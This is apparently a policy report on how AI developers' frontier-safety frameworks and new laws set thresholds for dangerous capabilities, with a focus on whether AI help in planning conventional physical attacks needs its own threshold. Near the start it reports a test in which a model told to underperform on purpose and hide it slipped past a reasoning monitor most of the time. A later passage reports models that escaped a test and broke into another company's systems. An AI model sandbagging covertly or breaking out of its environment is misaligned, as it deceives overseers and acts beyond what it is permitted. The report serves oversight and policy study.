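OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold and applied its safeguards for dangerous biological capability. The third test crossed the threshold only because OpenAI treated refusals as correct answers. That overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. But a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone may get past the refusal. Evaluators who test models on floor plans should also report scores both with and without refusals counted as correct.

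A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Astra was following instructions, though, so the result isn't evidence that it underperforms on purpose in real tests.

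### Which dangers have thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each of three dangers:

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making one without people |
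| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI that improves AI | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

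At the High level, OpenAI must tighten security. For weapons and cyberattacks, it must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. For cyberattacks, it must also have protection against the model's own unauthorised actions before using the model widely inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these applies to AI systems that could help people who have basic technical training, and the other to systems that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new weapons. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, though Anthropic currently measures this only for AI research. None is specifically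 about cyberattacks or conventional violence.

These thresholds no longer work as a simple stop rule. Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or had the required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to predict which result would stop a release.

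The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The cyber level depends on whether the model's help would increase expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to a measure of uplift than a hacking score is. The framework sets no separate level for conventional attacks.

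### Where physical attacks fall

The three developers therefore have no dedicated threshold for help with planning a shooting, a bombing with ordinary explosives or a break-in. They treat requests for such help as violations of their usage policies. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on everyday safety, which reports tests of how the model handles violent planning and harmful requests that combine text and images. A bad result in these tests could still delay a release, since OpenAI says the model must meet its "safety bar", but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for that bar.

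OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether a danger should have thresholds. The answers below are a judgement about whether conventional attacks meet those criteria, not OpenAI's assessment.

| Criterion | Does a conventional attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible way for AI to cause severe harm | Yes, though mainly through attacks on infrastructure |
| Tests can track the danger | Yes, with uplift trials |
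| The harm could be severe as OpenAI defines it | Rarely, from a single attack |
| The same people could not have done it at the same cost with the tools of 2021 | Disputed |
| The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy | Yes |

The fourth criterion is hard to apply. The information GAO's investigators got from the chatbots was public, which suggests that nothing was new, but OpenAI's wording also covers who could carry out the attack and what it would cost. A plan that a novice could make in hours instead of months might therefore count, though severity is the main obstacle.

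OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover cyber-physical attacks, and the framework names the hacking of industrial systems as one possible result of Critical capability. However, the thresholds measure a model's ability to break into systems and don't separately measure process knowledge. A new model that can explain any piping diagram but is no better at hacking than the last one could therefore keep the same cyber classification. In the earlier plant example, that kind of improvement raised the chance of damage more than perfect network skills did.

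### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical for cyberattacks. The decision took less than a month.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
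| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company acted before it was sure. This is a sensible rule for dangerous capabilities, because waiting for proof would mean continuing the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown both to the threshold and to an incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

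OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the classification. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI discounted this result because the model might have learned about the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

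This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples involve only a few products. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the results would apply to other systems. The AI Security Institute's later tests on Zero Energy supported its decision.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required a halt until the company had specified safeguards for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security rules but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It published the safeguards when it was already developing the model, then judged for itself that they were sufficient.

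Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

Critical status led OpenAI to restrict Astra's release with substantial safeguards rather than block it. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Monitoring for unauthorised actions added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. When a model is reported to have crossed a company's highest threshold, readers should check what the company then has to do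 and whether it wrote that requirement before seeing the results.

OpenAI now plans to extend the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing their most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case for a model that reads images could include the uplift and refusal results for physical attacks, even if no threshold had been set for those results.

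### What the law requires

Company frameworks helped shape the first laws on advanced models, according to GovAI. The main public rules and guidance are the EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Rule | What the developer must assess | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Help based on images |
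|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Systemic risks from the most capable models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the European Commission can also test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The code lists handling images and controlling physical systems among capabilities to consider |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, under a framework the developer publishes | The developer, which must disclose its use of outside evaluators; the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million per violation | No separate provision |
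| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, after amendments | The developer, with a state office for oversight | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No separate provision |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Risks of deliberate misuse | The developer | None, because the guidance is voluntary | No separate threshold |

The EU code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category covers attacks on infrastructure through computers. Conventional attacks aren't on the list, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety. A developer that left out conventional attacks could reasonably be asked why.

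California's law is narrower, although its casualty threshold is far below OpenAI's figure of thousands. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A bombing could cause that much harm, but the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Planning a conventional bombing with a chatbot's advice doesn't meet any of these conditions. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, which could rule out much of what GAO obtained.

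SB 53 makes some company promises enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes under the law. But Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in separate compliance documents, so an assessor shouldn't assume that breaking a commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* carries a legal penalty. New York's law, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027.

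Whether these laws apply also depends on size. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Small open-weight models, such as Yu and colleagues' retrained map reader, would probably fall outside both laws.

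NIST's draft is the most useful of the four for designing an assessment. It advises developers to describe plausible misuse, decide how much risk they will accept, measure the risk before release and monitor it afterwards. An evaluator can apply these steps to floor plans even if no law mentions floor plans.

### What Congress has done since the covert tests

GAO made no recommendations in its November 2026 report on the covert tests. In its 2024 report on infrastructure, it advised DHS to improve the guidance that agencies use to assess AI risks in their sectors. DHS agreed, but that guidance doesn't cover when a company may release a chatbot.

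Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the covert tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. Hassan says a major attack planned with AI is "a question of when — not if" unless Congress acts. She announced a hearing but no bill text, so it is too early to say whether she favours mandatory tests, release thresholds or something else.

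The hearing could examine when models are tested. By the time GAO published its results, companies could reply that the models were out of date. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings. A public body that tested models before release and gave developers enough detail to reproduce a failure would avoid both problems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, supports stronger public institutions for such testing. OpenAI has an interest in shaping rules it will have to follow, but the proposal would make the company's safety judgements easier to check.

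### Whether physical attacks need their own threshold

One reason to set a dedicated threshold for conventional attacks is that an attacker may need only a vehicle or a legal firearm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs rare skills, a laboratory and organisms that are hard to get, and lacking any one of these can stop them even if a model answers every question. If planning is one of the few obstacles to a conventional attack, a model that removes it could matter more than one that helps with a single step in making a biological weapon.

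Thresholds based on single events can also overlook harm that builds up. If a model enabled 40 extra attacks a year that each killed five people, it would cause 200 deaths a year, but no single attack would come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If another model created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed 100,000 people, its expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. That is half as many, yet only the second danger would qualify for a threshold.

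Opponents of a dedicated threshold can use the same arithmetic. If the disaster killed a million people, its expected toll would be 1,000 a year, and society might never recover from it as it does from smaller attacks. Police, guards and emergency services already limit the harm from conventional violence, and a developer can tighten its safeguards after a failure. A company that halts development over every serious crime may also have less attention for the few dangers whose harm could not be undone. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its high threshold, saying the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

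A threshold that bars the release of any model able to write a viable plan would be useless. All four platforms in GAO's tests produced viable plans, so the rule would block every leading product and couldn't distinguish a slightly useful model from a very useful one.

OpenAI faced a similar choice over persuasion, which it removed from its framework. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now relies on rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that a danger could need a response from society and still belong in a developer's framework. The same is true of physical attacks. Locks and guards will always matter, but developers should still measure how much their models add to the risk.

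The two sides disagree most if crossing a threshold must halt development. A lower tier could instead require an uplift trial, a published refusal score and safeguards suited to the result. This would address the cumulative harm from smaller attacks while reserving a halt for possible catastrophes. It would add cost, and some developers would do only the minimum, but it would at least produce the evidence that both sides lack.

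### A specimen decision table

The table below uses **invented numbers** to illustrate how such a tier might work for a model that reads images. Uplift is given in percentage points for novices on a harmless task, using the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The refusal result is the share of harmful requests that still get useful help when testers persist.

| Reading plans and photographs | Uplift, upper end | Harmful requests answered | Release option |
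|---|---|---|---|
| No better than untrained people | Measure planning from text alone | Report the rate | No special limit on images; base the decision on the text results |
| Better than untrained people | Under 5 points | Report the rate and fix failures | General release; open weights possible |
| Better than untrained people | 5 to 15 points | Under 1% | General release through a monitored service, without open weights |
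| Better than untrained people | 5 to 15 points | 1% or more | Detailed help with site plans for verified users only |
| Better than untrained people | Over 15 points | Under 1% | Verified users only, after outside review |
| Better than untrained people | Over 15 points | 1% or more | No release until the safeguards improve |

For open-weight models, the reading and uplift results would have to come from a version retrained not to refuse. In every row, the model should also answer at least 90% of harmless requests about the same pictures.

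Using the upper end of the interval makes uncertainty count against a wider release. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 17 of 100 succeed with it. The uplift is 7 percentage points, but the interval runs from about −2 to 16, so the model falls in the strictest band. With 400 people per group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 12 and the model would move down a band. A developer that wants fewer restrictions therefore has a reason to pay for the larger trial, whereas under a rule based on statistical significance it would benefit from running a small one.

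The limits should be stricter where an attack could do more damage. Five points of uplift in understanding a chemical works could lead to more harm than five points in finding a room in an office, so a developer would need a separate version of the table for industrial plants. A missing result should count as the worst result in its column. Showing that a model meets the 1% limit takes about 300 independent requests with no harmful answers.
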